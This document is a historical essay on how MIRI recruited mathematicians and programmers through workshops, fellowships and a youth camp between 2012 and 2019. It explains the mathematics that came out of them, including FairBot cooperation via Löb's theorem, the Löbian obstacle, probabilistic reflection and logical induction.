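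These workshops reversed the approach of April 2013, when MIRI tried many problems to see which were tractable. The 2015 guests came to learn about one topic from MIRI's newly published agenda and began projects within it. They had only three days, and less opportunity than the 2013 participants to change the direction of the research.

### The Summer Fellows Program

MIRI also sponsored a longer programme that July. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes it as a way to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute to alignment research. The programme and the six workshops were meant to ease the institute's "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do research in MIRI's style. CFAR organised the programme at short notice and went ahead once it was confident of finding at least 14 good participants. Applicants needed mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but no particular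 qualification.

MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports that the summer's events led to two job offers, to Garrabrant and Bárász. Garrabrant had been a guest at the first introductory workshop. Bárász attended none of the six workshops, so he was presumably at the fellows programme. In a passage quoted by Timelines, Open Philanthropy understood the programme to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI", though it was much less positive about CFAR's other progress.

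All four of the researchers MIRI hired in 2015 had been involved with it before that summer. LaVictoire had joined in March, and Taylor and Critch had both first attended a workshop in April 2013. Only Garrabrant was new that year, and he had already visited in 2014 and helped to start MIRIx. Even people who did well at a short workshop had usually known MIRI for at least a year before they joined.

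CFAR and MIRI repeated the programme every summer up to 2019, for a time as the AI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI (2018) reported that applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to over 170 for 30 places in 2018. The 2018 programme was "more mathematically flavored" than the one before, and ended with participants publishing a burst of short analyses.

The workshops always covered more than mathematics. In *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, their announcement for 2019, CFAR and MIRI promised training in noticing one's own biases and confusions, a survey of disagreements within the field, and several days of research alongside MIRI's staff. It would be hard to tell from a participant's later work which part of the programme had mattered.

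### Machine learning from 2016

In August 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, on the alignment of advanced machine learning systems. Half of the research team would work on it while the other half continued with agent foundations. Jessica Taylor, who led the new programme, had first attended a workshop in April 2013 as a Stanford researcher, so someone MIRI had met through the workshops changed what MIRI worked on.

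When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public that October, Soares said he saw the new programme as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives, not as a change of strategy. Taylor said that the topics were neglected and that concrete learning systems were easy to think about. She added that she would have found it difficult to think about alignment without considering how feedback might train a system to do good things. The explanation that recruits shaped the agenda fits her case well, but her influence brought MIRI closer to the rest of AI research. If mathematical recruits made the work formal, one would have expected her to move it further away.

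MIRI ran four workshops on machine learning between August 2016 and April 2017. They covered problems that researchers could model in existing systems, such as how to design an AI that avoids side effects. Some of the work was still quite mathematical. At the first workshop, participants looked for a formal model of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

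Eight of the 11 people at that first workshop had already attended one of MIRI's meetings on logic or decision theory. Besides MIRI's own researchers, they included Christiano, Cameron Freer (who had been to two workshops in 2013), and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (both guests in 2015). MIRI had described the workshop as one for researchers with machine learning backgrounds, and it found most of them among its earlier guests. Some people who had spent a weekend on decision theory were evidently able and willing to work on other topics when MIRI asked them to.

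By the following spring the two groups had separated. MIRI held a workshop on agent foundations one weekend in March 2017 and one on machine learning the next weekend. Only LaVictoire attended both. The roster lists no machine learning workshops after that. By November Taylor was working independently and Critch was at UC Berkeley. Garrabrant was the only one of the four researchers hired in 2015 who attended that month's workshop as MIRI staff.

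### Workshops for programmers

MIRI changed its recruiting again in 2018. It had begun new research, most of it unpublished, that required software, and it wanted to hire about ten people by the end of 2019. MIRI (2018) told its donors that it was now recruiting from a "much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists". The new work benefited from a larger team and needed skills that were much easier to hire for.

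MIRI therefore worked with CFAR to start a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which ran from February 2018 to early 2020. MIRI paid for participants to spend four or five days in a former bed-and-breakfast on the Californian coast. They discussed AI risk and possible research directions, and took classes similar to CFAR's. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers recruited many of them from communities whose "thinking styles" seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who build programs from functions similar to those in mathematics.

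Although MIRI was now looking for programmers, it still favoured those with a taste for abstraction. Its best-known recruit of 2018 was Edward Kmett, a leading developer in the functional language Haskell. MIRI (2019) wanted programmers who loved "hunting for the most appropriate abstractions" and hoped to answer the deepest questions in computer science. Muehlhauser might have written something similar about mathematicians in 2012. The preference persisted after both the research and the profession MIRI hired from had changed, which suggests that it was part of MIRI's culture and did not depend on a particular set of open problems.

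MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that one participant in the first eight AIRCS workshops joined its staff, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to work for other safety organisations. If the workshops had about 15 participants each, as later ones did, MIRI hired one of about 120 participants in the first year. MIRI also spent about $170,000 on nine interns in 2018, partly because it had to offer engineers competitive wages.

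For some participants, the workshops were also an extended interview. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur describes attending one while MIRI was considering him for an internship, which he found awkward. MIRI's recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, replied that Arthur was a smart, good programmer who had done well in a paid two-day trial project. Shlegeris had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in immediately, and the workshop confirmed this. A programmer could thus be invited for technical ability and then turned down for not knowing the field's ideas well enough. Muehlhauser had reached a similar view of mathematicians in 2014.

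By 2019 MIRI was recruiting through two programmes. It typically drew its hires and trial employees from AIRCS, while the fellows programme catered more to mathematicians, especially those interested in what MIRI now called "embedded agency", the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. The order of events supports the view that MIRI's research agenda determined whom it recruited. In 2017 it started research that needed software and then looked for programmers, and it kept a separate programme for mathematicians because its work on agent foundations continued.

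### Those who stayed with theory

Garrabrant had the kind of career MIRI's recruiting was meant to produce. He went from a local group in Los Angeles to MIRI's staff in under two years. In 2016, while walking to work, he came up with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. By 2018 he was leading the research on agent foundations.

Demski took longer to join the staff. He attended a workshop in July 2013, visited in 2014, became a paid associate in 2015 and was on the staff by November 2017. In late 2018 he turned against what he called the "classical decision-theory" mindset, in which learning and deciding are separate problems, and started to use learning theory instead. He still worked on theory, but on a subject closer to machine learning.

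Vanessa Kosoy attended a workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015 and became a paid research associate, working largely on her own framework. In 2019, at a workshop attached to a major machine learning conference, she presented a paper on how a learning agent can avoid traps with a little help. The paper was mathematical research about learning systems, so work on machine learning could also be formal.

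Eisenstat moved from deep learning to the foundations of reasoning and agency, while most of the field moved the other way. MIRI hired him from Google, where he had worked on constructing deep learning models automatically (MIRI 2017). By 2018 he had produced several of what MIRI considered its most significant published results.

### Those who took up machine learning

Christiano attended the first workshop in 2012 and four more on logic and decision theory by May 2014. Jan Leike, from the University of Freiburg, attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 and another in 2015. He, Taylor and Fallenstein then solved a longstanding problem in game theory using tools from MIRI's research.

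In 2017 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and Leike, at DeepMind, published an experiment with Dario Amodei and others. People compared pairs of short video clips showing a simulated robot or a computer game, and a neural network learned from their choices what they wanted the system to do. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

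Jacob Hilton, a mathematician, was also at the Oxford workshop and returned in 2015. He later joined OpenAI and then the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded in 2021. The center looks for mathematical ways to explain what neural networks do. Hilton and Christiano both went into machine learning and then returned to fairly formal work, though on a different subject from MIRI's.

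Krakovna and Evan Hubinger are weaker examples of mathematicians changing course. Krakovna, who attended in 2015 while at Harvard and became a researcher at DeepMind, was among the people MIRI invited in 2016 for their machine learning background. Hubinger was a programmer who had designed a functional language. He came to MIRI as an intern in 2018, when it was looking for programmers like him, and joined the staff the next year. While an intern he was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper with Garrabrant and others on the danger that a trained system might acquire its own goals. He moved to Anthropic in 2023.

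### Whether mathematical recruits had to produce formal research

Recruiting mathematicians was probably not enough to make alignment research formal. Christiano, Leike and Hilton all had the ability to work on MIRI's problems and did so for a time, but they ran experiments at other organisations, where they had different colleagues and plenty of computing power.

These examples are limited evidence, partly because people who became prominent in AI safety are easier to trace than those who left the field, and may not be typical. Will Sawin and Jeremy Hahn, for example, attended in 2013 from Princeton and Harvard and went on to careers in pure mathematics. Machine learning also grew greatly during the decade and drew in people from physics, statistics and other subjects. Mathematicians who moved into it after 2015 were doing what many technical people did, whatever they thought of agent foundations.

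Where people worked seems to have mattered more than what they had studied. MIRI paid all four of the theorists, three as employees and Kosoy as an associate. Christiano, Leike, Hilton and Krakovna never joined its staff. MIRI's money and the colleagues it provided may have let the theorists continue research that hardly anyone else would fund. But MIRI may also have hired people who already preferred theory, and the others may have looked for work elsewhere because they did not. In 2016 MIRI said that its ideal researcher could take a difficult philosophical problem and "break off parts" to formalise, which describes Garrabrant much better than it describes most machine learning researchers.

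Hubinger and Taylor both worked on machine learning while MIRI employed them, which is evidence that it did not simply instruct its staff to do formal work. In 2019 MIRI wrote that individual researchers' views and tastes tended to decide its more mathematical work, and that it did not expect its researchers to agree about the problem. In an organisation run this way, hiring largely determined the research.

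## What the workshops proved

Four pieces of work show what kind of mathematics came out of MIRI's workshops. Three date from 2013 and concern programs that cooperate, agents that build other agents, and systems that reason about their own beliefs. The fourth, from 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The first two depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

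### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and because strings can be coded as numbers, PA can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for the statement that P has a proof in PA.

Löb showed that PA proves "if □P, then P" only when it already proves P. This is surprising because the statement means only that a proof of P would be reliable, and one would expect PA to prove that for every P.

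This follows from Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if □P, then P", and we add to it the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that PA has no proof of P. If PA has no proof of P, assuming that P is false cannot lead to a contradiction, because any such contradiction would give a proof of P. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

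Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness, but it also provides a shortcut for proofs. To prove P, it is enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate (2 points each) than if they both defect (1 point each). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the game between two computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

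Economists and computer scientists had worked on this question for about 30 years. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Two copies of the McAfee–Howard program are in equilibrium and cooperate. But this cooperation is very fragile, as Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If someone adds a comment to one copy, the programs defect against each other. Simulating the opponent does not help either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

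FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only truths, no opponent can take advantage of FairBot, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems equally possible that both cooperate or that both defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The proof that they cooperate has four steps:

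1. By the definition of FairBot, if PA proves B, the first program cooperates, so □B implies A. In the same way, □A implies B.
2. So if PA proves both A and B, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because they depend only on the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".

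Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects only if it finds none. If two copies of a program instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated only if they found none, both would defect by the same four steps.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

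FairBot's main fault is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, when it could score more by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this with a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests.

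The stronger system is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA does not prove falsehoods of this sort, which PA cannot prove about itself. A PrudentBot that used plain PA for both tests could therefore never confirm that FairBot had passed the second, and it would defect even against a copy of itself.

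Barasz and colleagues argued that it is acceptable to exploit a program that always cooperates, and compared such a program to the common cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, so in a sense it "cooperates" by not doing so, but nobody thinks this is a reason to infect one's friends in return.

They also looked for a best possible program and found several obstacles. If two programs of this general type ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no program can do at least as well as every rival against every opponent.

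The model requires each program to see the other's real source code and to find a proof if one exists, however long. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that this is artificial. They asked whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single round, and answered "no, not yet". A practical FairBot would have to stop after checking all proofs up to some length. They stated that the result still holds if the limit is high enough, since logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but the search could still take impossibly long. Critch later worked out such a version in detail, applied it to programs with limited resources, and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

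FairBot predated the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev, one of the outsiders on the decision theory mailing list, had proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and the paper reproduces his proof with his permission. Patrick LaVictoire had also worked on the problem earlier, and he and others improved that work at the April 2013 workshop. The published paper places FairBot in a general class of programs whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents, and gives a method for calculating how any two of them will play. Two of its authors wrote software that checked the results.

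The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order does not show who contributed most. MIRI cited the work as LaVictoire's, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions that a version with a different author order appeared at a 2014 AI conference workshop. Researchers still use the result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem in an appendix, as an example of program equilibrium.

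### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots but causes trouble for an agent that builds another agent, a problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their 2013 paper on "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it builds a successor like itself, which builds another, the way identical tiles cover a floor. The LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling Agents* describes the central question as how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep its goals.

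Suppose an agent uses a formal system T, at least as strong as PA, and takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same system and rule. The successor will face situations the first agent has not foreseen, so the first agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one. It needs a general argument, and the obvious one is that the successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action achieves the goal, so whatever it does will achieve the goal.

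This argument assumes that what the successor proves in T is true. For each possible action, the agent must therefore prove in T the statement "if T proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does". By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if it already proves that the action achieves the goal. But the agent wanted a successor so that it could avoid working this out for every action in advance. It therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The same difficulty arises if the agent wants to rewrite its own code, since the rewritten agent is also a successor.

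The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T1 be T with an extra axiom saying that T's proofs are reliable, T2 be T1 with a similar axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T2 can trust one that uses T1, which can trust one that uses T. But each generation loses a level, and after a fixed number of generations no levels remain. An AI that improved itself many times would become less able to trust its own work, which is the opposite of what its designers would want.

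The agent could try to avoid the problem by checking only that its successor follows the same rule, without proving that the rule leads to good actions. This would let it make exact copies of itself but would not help it improve its system of reasoning, because it would have no grounds for preferring a better rule to a worse one.

By the end of 2013, researchers had several partial remedies. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "infinite waterfall" replaces a finite stack of systems with an endless sequence in which each system trusts the next, so the agents never run out of levels. Benya Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" gives every agent the same system, which includes an unspecified whole number κ. An agent shows that its actions are safe for κ steps, and it trusts its successor's proofs with κ reduced by one. Because κ has no fixed value, the successor can start again with the full κ.

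Neither remedy is satisfactory. Fallenstein later showed that one form of parametric polymorphism still loses mathematical strength, and the waterfall leads to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, now or later. If it trusts its successor completely, it can prove that the successor will get the button pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. A good solution has to let an agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it can postpone its task forever.

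The mathematician Nik Weaver wrote a response that replaced truth with a weaker notion, "assertibility". Such a system can prove that all its theorems are assertible without also proving that they are all true. Weaver gave a tutorial on the idea on the first day of the December 2013 workshop, and Fallenstein wrote comments on how it might apply to trust between AIs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had been working on the problem since 2009, before the workshops began. Fallenstein supplied a new method, and according to MIRI, participants improved it at the April 2013 workshop.

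### Truth and probability

If an agent could state "everything my successor believes is true" and reason from it, much of the difficulty would disappear. But Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language expressive enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence G meaning "G is not true", and G would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

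Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described two standard responses in a passage that MIRI printed in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). One is to discuss a language's truths only in a richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. They found the second response unsatisfying because the language then cannot express which sentences are undefined, and these can include many useful statements that refer to themselves.

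Their alternative, in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", was to replace truth with probability. A function P gives every sentence in the language a probability, and the language also contains a symbol for P, so that it can talk about its own probabilities. These must satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

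If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system therefore represents its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but not exactly.

The qualification matters for sentences that refer to their own probability, such as the sentence G, defined as "the probability of G is less than 1".

Suppose first that P(G) is less than 1. By the reflection principle, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1. G is equivalent to that statement, so P(G) is 1. This contradicts the supposition, so P(G) must be 1.

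Seen from outside the system, G is false, because its probability is 1, not less than 1. But the system assigns probability 1 to G, so it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1. Since P(G) lies between 0.999 and 2, the reflection principle makes the system assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is greater than 0.999. The same holds for 0.999999 and every other fraction below 1. Within the system, P(G) therefore falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

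That is odd but consistent, because any finite number of these beliefs can be true together. If the principle had required the system to know its probabilities exactly, the system would have been certain that G had probability 1, and therefore that G was false, so P(G) would have been 0 as well as 1.

The drawback is that the system assigns certainty to a slightly false statement about itself. Demski noted in a comment on the draft that the system would accept some strict inequalities that were not true. Christiano agreed but thought this a modest limitation. He compared it to programming, where he never relied on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

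The result had more serious limitations. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but gives no way to compute it. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said that nobody had yet shown whether it could overcome the Löbian obstacle. Gary Drescher soon described a simple choice in which probabilities that satisfied all the conditions still led an agent to take the worse of two options.

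A reader of the public draft also noticed that the main theorem, as written, was trivial, since anyone could satisfy it by giving every sentence in the original language a probability of 0 or 1. Fallenstein replied that the theorem was misstated and should have covered the extended language, not only the original one, and that the proof established this stronger claim.

The idea of using probability in this result was Christiano's, though Tarski's theorem and the Löbian obstacle were both older than the workshop. MIRI credits him with the idea in *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano brought it to the November 2012 workshop, and the four participants spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. The day after the workshop should have ended, they found one that seemed to work. Yudkowsky thought that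 without the AI problem to motivate them, they would have stopped at the negative results. If he was right, the agenda influenced how long they kept trying as well as what they worked on.

Philosophers were interested in the same puzzles. Michael Caie had published on probability and self-reference. Catrin Campbell-Moore of Munich, who took part in the Oxford workshop in November 2013, published a reply to him in 2015. Her work on self-referential probability belongs to academic philosophy and is worth doing regardless of any connection with AI.

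### The reports of December 2013

MIRI had been slow to write up its results, so participants in the December 2013 workshop wrote theirs during the meeting and in the days after it. MIRI published seven short reports:

| Author | Affiliation at the time | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Hahn | Harvard | "Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Metamathematics" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | "The Procrastination Paradox" |
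| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol | "An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent" |
| Nate Soares | Google | "Fallenstein's Monster" |
| Nisan Stiennon | Stanford | "Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined" |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol | "The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism" |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol | "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism" |

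John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, attended the workshop and wrote two blog posts about it. He was a good person to explain the work to outsiders. He had been writing a regular online series on mathematical physics since the early 1990s, according to *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014), another blogger's post about his account. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein advised readers to start with Baez's introduction to the two main themes.

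The first theme was how to learn about mathematics from examples. Discovering a larger pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) should make one slightly more confident that there are infinitely many. To work out how much more confident, one needs initial probabilities for all mathematical statements. In 2012, Demski had proposed assigning these by building up a theory from randomly chosen sentences, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the theory.

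Fallenstein gave an example in which this goes wrong. Suppose there is evidence that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property Q. One would then expect an arbitrary number in that range to have Q with 90 per cent probability. Demski's method can give about 50 per cent for a number with a short description, because it tends to choose short sentences early, before the 90 per cent rule has had much effect. One reader was not convinced and blamed the way the report took account of the evidence. He argued that discarding every theory that conflicts with the 90 per cent rule gives the right answer in a simple case.

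The other theme, to judge by the reports, was how a reasoning system can trust itself and its successors. Such reasoning can go wrong, as in the 5-and-10 problem, where an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs of what would follow from each choice. If it proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, because a false assumption implies anything. That proof seems to justify taking the $5. It is hard to say what "if I took the $10" should mean for a program whose code already fixes its choice.

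Six of the seven reports came from people who were not on MIRI's staff at the time, but most of the reports take up questions that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had raised in their paper on tiling agents. Because the participants wrote them quickly, the reports are better evidence of when people had their ideas than most of MIRI's publications are.

### Logical induction

The 2013 workshops left two problems unsolved: how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and how a reasoner could trust its own future conclusions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addressed both with a single definition.

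Slides for a talk by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues contrast two kinds of uncertainty. The probability that a fair ten-sided die will land on 7 is 10 per cent, however long one thinks about it. The probability that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7 might also be 10 per cent after a minute's thought, but after a day's work it might be 1 per cent, and with unlimited time it is zero. The problem is to explain what makes the intermediate figures reasonable.

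Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A slow process of deduction adds proved theorems to a list over time.

A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, the trader has a net worth in each possible world that is consistent with the theorems published so far, where consistency is judged only by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount in any of these worlds but can rise without limit.

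For instance, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader risks losing what it has spent. Afterwards it is certain to make 50 cents on every share, so its total profit has no limit.

A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the shares must be worth at least $10 together.

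The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A reasoner that satisfies it is called a logical inductor. Bruno de Finetti and others had justified the ordinary rules of probability similarly, by showing that a bookmaker could take unlimited money from anyone who broke them. But that bookmaker could win by knowing a mathematical fact that the other person had not worked out, so only someone who knew every consequence of their beliefs would be safe. The new criterion protects a reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power, a standard that a computer program can meet.

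One obstacle was a version of the liar paradox. Let χ be the sentence "The price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, a share in χ is worth $1, and a trader should buy. If it is 50 cents or more, the share is worthless, and a trader should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

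This also suggests how to build a logical inductor. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to a single combined trader and sets prices from which the combined trader cannot profit. Since the algorithm eventually adds every efficient trader, none can exploit the market.

Most of the consequences follow from one kind of argument, which shows that an efficient trader could make money if the prices lacked some desirable property. In the simplest case, if the price of a sentence kept moving below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, with no limit on its total profit. The price must therefore approach a fixed value. By similar arguments, the final prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

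A more useful property is that a logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run as its input grows. On day n, it may be far too early to run the program on n. But the statement "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and always provable. From some day on, a logical inductor gives each new statement of this kind a probability close to 1 on the day it comes up. Otherwise, a trader could buy the shares at a low price and wait for the proofs.

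If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to give each far-off digit about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. It also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately and to expect its future probabilities to be better than its present ones. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle lacks this last property, though the inductor has it as a probability and not a proof. Logical induction does not solve the original problem, because a logical inductor holds beliefs but takes no actions.

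Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner, and show that logical inductors have the first 12. They designed the algorithm to satisfy only two of these, that it is computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and the other ten follow. That is a good reason to think the definition captures something important, although they chose the list themselves and accept that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm satisfies some of the properties.

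The logical inductor gives up a requirement that was studied at the July 2013 workshop. In 1964 Haim Gaifman had suggested that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true general claim, such as "every number has this property", should become certain of it in the end. At the workshop, Demski, Will Sawin and others showed that a system that meets this apparently modest requirement can end up giving probability zero to some true statements of a more complicated form, such as "for every number x there is a number y that has a certain relation to x". Their result helped to establish what properties a system like the logical inductor could have.

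"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "ultimately impractical". Most of the algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. A logical inductor could assign absurd probabilities to every statement its user cares about for longer than anyone could wait. It also uses computing time inefficiently, because it has to take account of an ever larger collection of traders. It cannot choose which questions to spend that time on, which is one of the main things a reasoner with limited time needs to do.

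The problem was much older than MIRI. I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that ordinary probability does not allow for uncertainty about logic. Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules in 1967, and Ellery Eells discussed their faults in 1990. Garrabrant and colleagues used Demski's 2012 work for their framework. Their market resembles one that Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used in 2012 to design a learning algorithm, and the restriction to efficient traders draws partly on Scott Aaronson's argument that philosophers should pay attention to computational complexity.

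Logical uncertainty was also on Soares and Fallenstein's agenda before Garrabrant joined MIRI. Garrabrant and colleagues then wrote several papers, each formalising one or two of the desired properties. His new contribution was a single criterion that implied most of these properties.

### Who brought the questions and who brought the methods

| Work | Earlier work on the question | Source of the main idea | Connection with MIRI at the time |
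|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz (1984–2004) | Slepnev | On its decision theory mailing list |
| Löbian obstacle | Schmidhuber (2003) | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | Founder and long-standing collaborator |
| Definability of truth | Tarski (1930s) | Christiano | Research associate |
| Logical induction | Good (1950) to Demski (2012) | Garrabrant | Employee |

The questions in all four cases came from academic work or from Yudkowsky and his early collaborators, not from mathematicians whom MIRI met through its workshops. MIRI had taken up each question before the person who made the most progress on it arrived. This counts against the view that the recruits turned an informal research programme into a formal one.

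The newcomers did change the methods. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had tried to solve the problem of trust by arranging formal systems so that one could prove another reliable. Christiano replaced proof with probability, and Garrabrant added markets and limits on computing time. Giving up certainty brought the work somewhat closer to the rest of AI research, in which probability is central. A group with only logicians in it might have stayed with proofs for longer. But the new methods were also mathematical, and the newcomers' work was no more or less formal than what came before.

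The author lists suggest that Yudkowsky's personal involvement became less important. He was an author of all three 2013 papers. *Logical Induction* has five authors, all of whom worked at MIRI, and he is not one of them. By 2016, people MIRI had found mostly through its workshops could produce this kind of research without him as a co-author, though he may have influenced it in ways that author lists don't show.

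Slepnev proved the central fact about FairBot before the workshop's participants built their theory on it, which adds to the evidence for a common cause. But he belonged to the mailing list that grew out of MIRI's 2010 workshop, so his work was not fully independent of the institute.

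## Summer camps for competition students

MIRI's workshops were for adults who could already do research, but it also wanted to meet mathematicians earlier, partly through SPARC, its free camp for high-school students. Two months before the first camp in August 2012, Muehlhauser estimated in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that it would cost about $30,000, six times what MIRI later expected to spend on a typical research workshop. He planned no classes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but thought the camp would draw talented young people towards doing good efficiently.

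A commenter doubted that SPARC would achieve more than established mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS, which had experienced teachers and more money, and suggested that the institute could approach those camps' students a few years later. Someone from the institute's side replied that those camps taught different things and did not "put these young students into contact with us". Contact with the institute was therefore part of SPARC's purpose, even without lessons on AI. Another commenter pointed out that SPARC's dates overlapped with three of the seven best-known summer programmes, so it would compete with them for students. But the organisers had already found as many strong students as they could take, by posting invitations to those they wanted.

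The institute and CFAR sponsored the week-long camp at the University of California, Berkeley. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Paul Christiano, one of the main organisers, reported that it had attracted many of the best high-school mathematicians. He hoped its success would show CFAR how to reach a wider audience and improve CFAR's reputation.

Christiano organised the 2013 camp with Jacob Steinhardt, another former IMO contestant, and CFAR. Critch described it as a camp for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. He taught there, as did Nisan Stiennon and Yan Zhang, who had also competed at the IMO. The teachers had close ties to MIRI, and at least three of the five (Christiano, Critch and Stiennon) took part in its research workshops that year. Steinhardt, however, doubted that MIRI's work on decision theory was relevant to AI safety.

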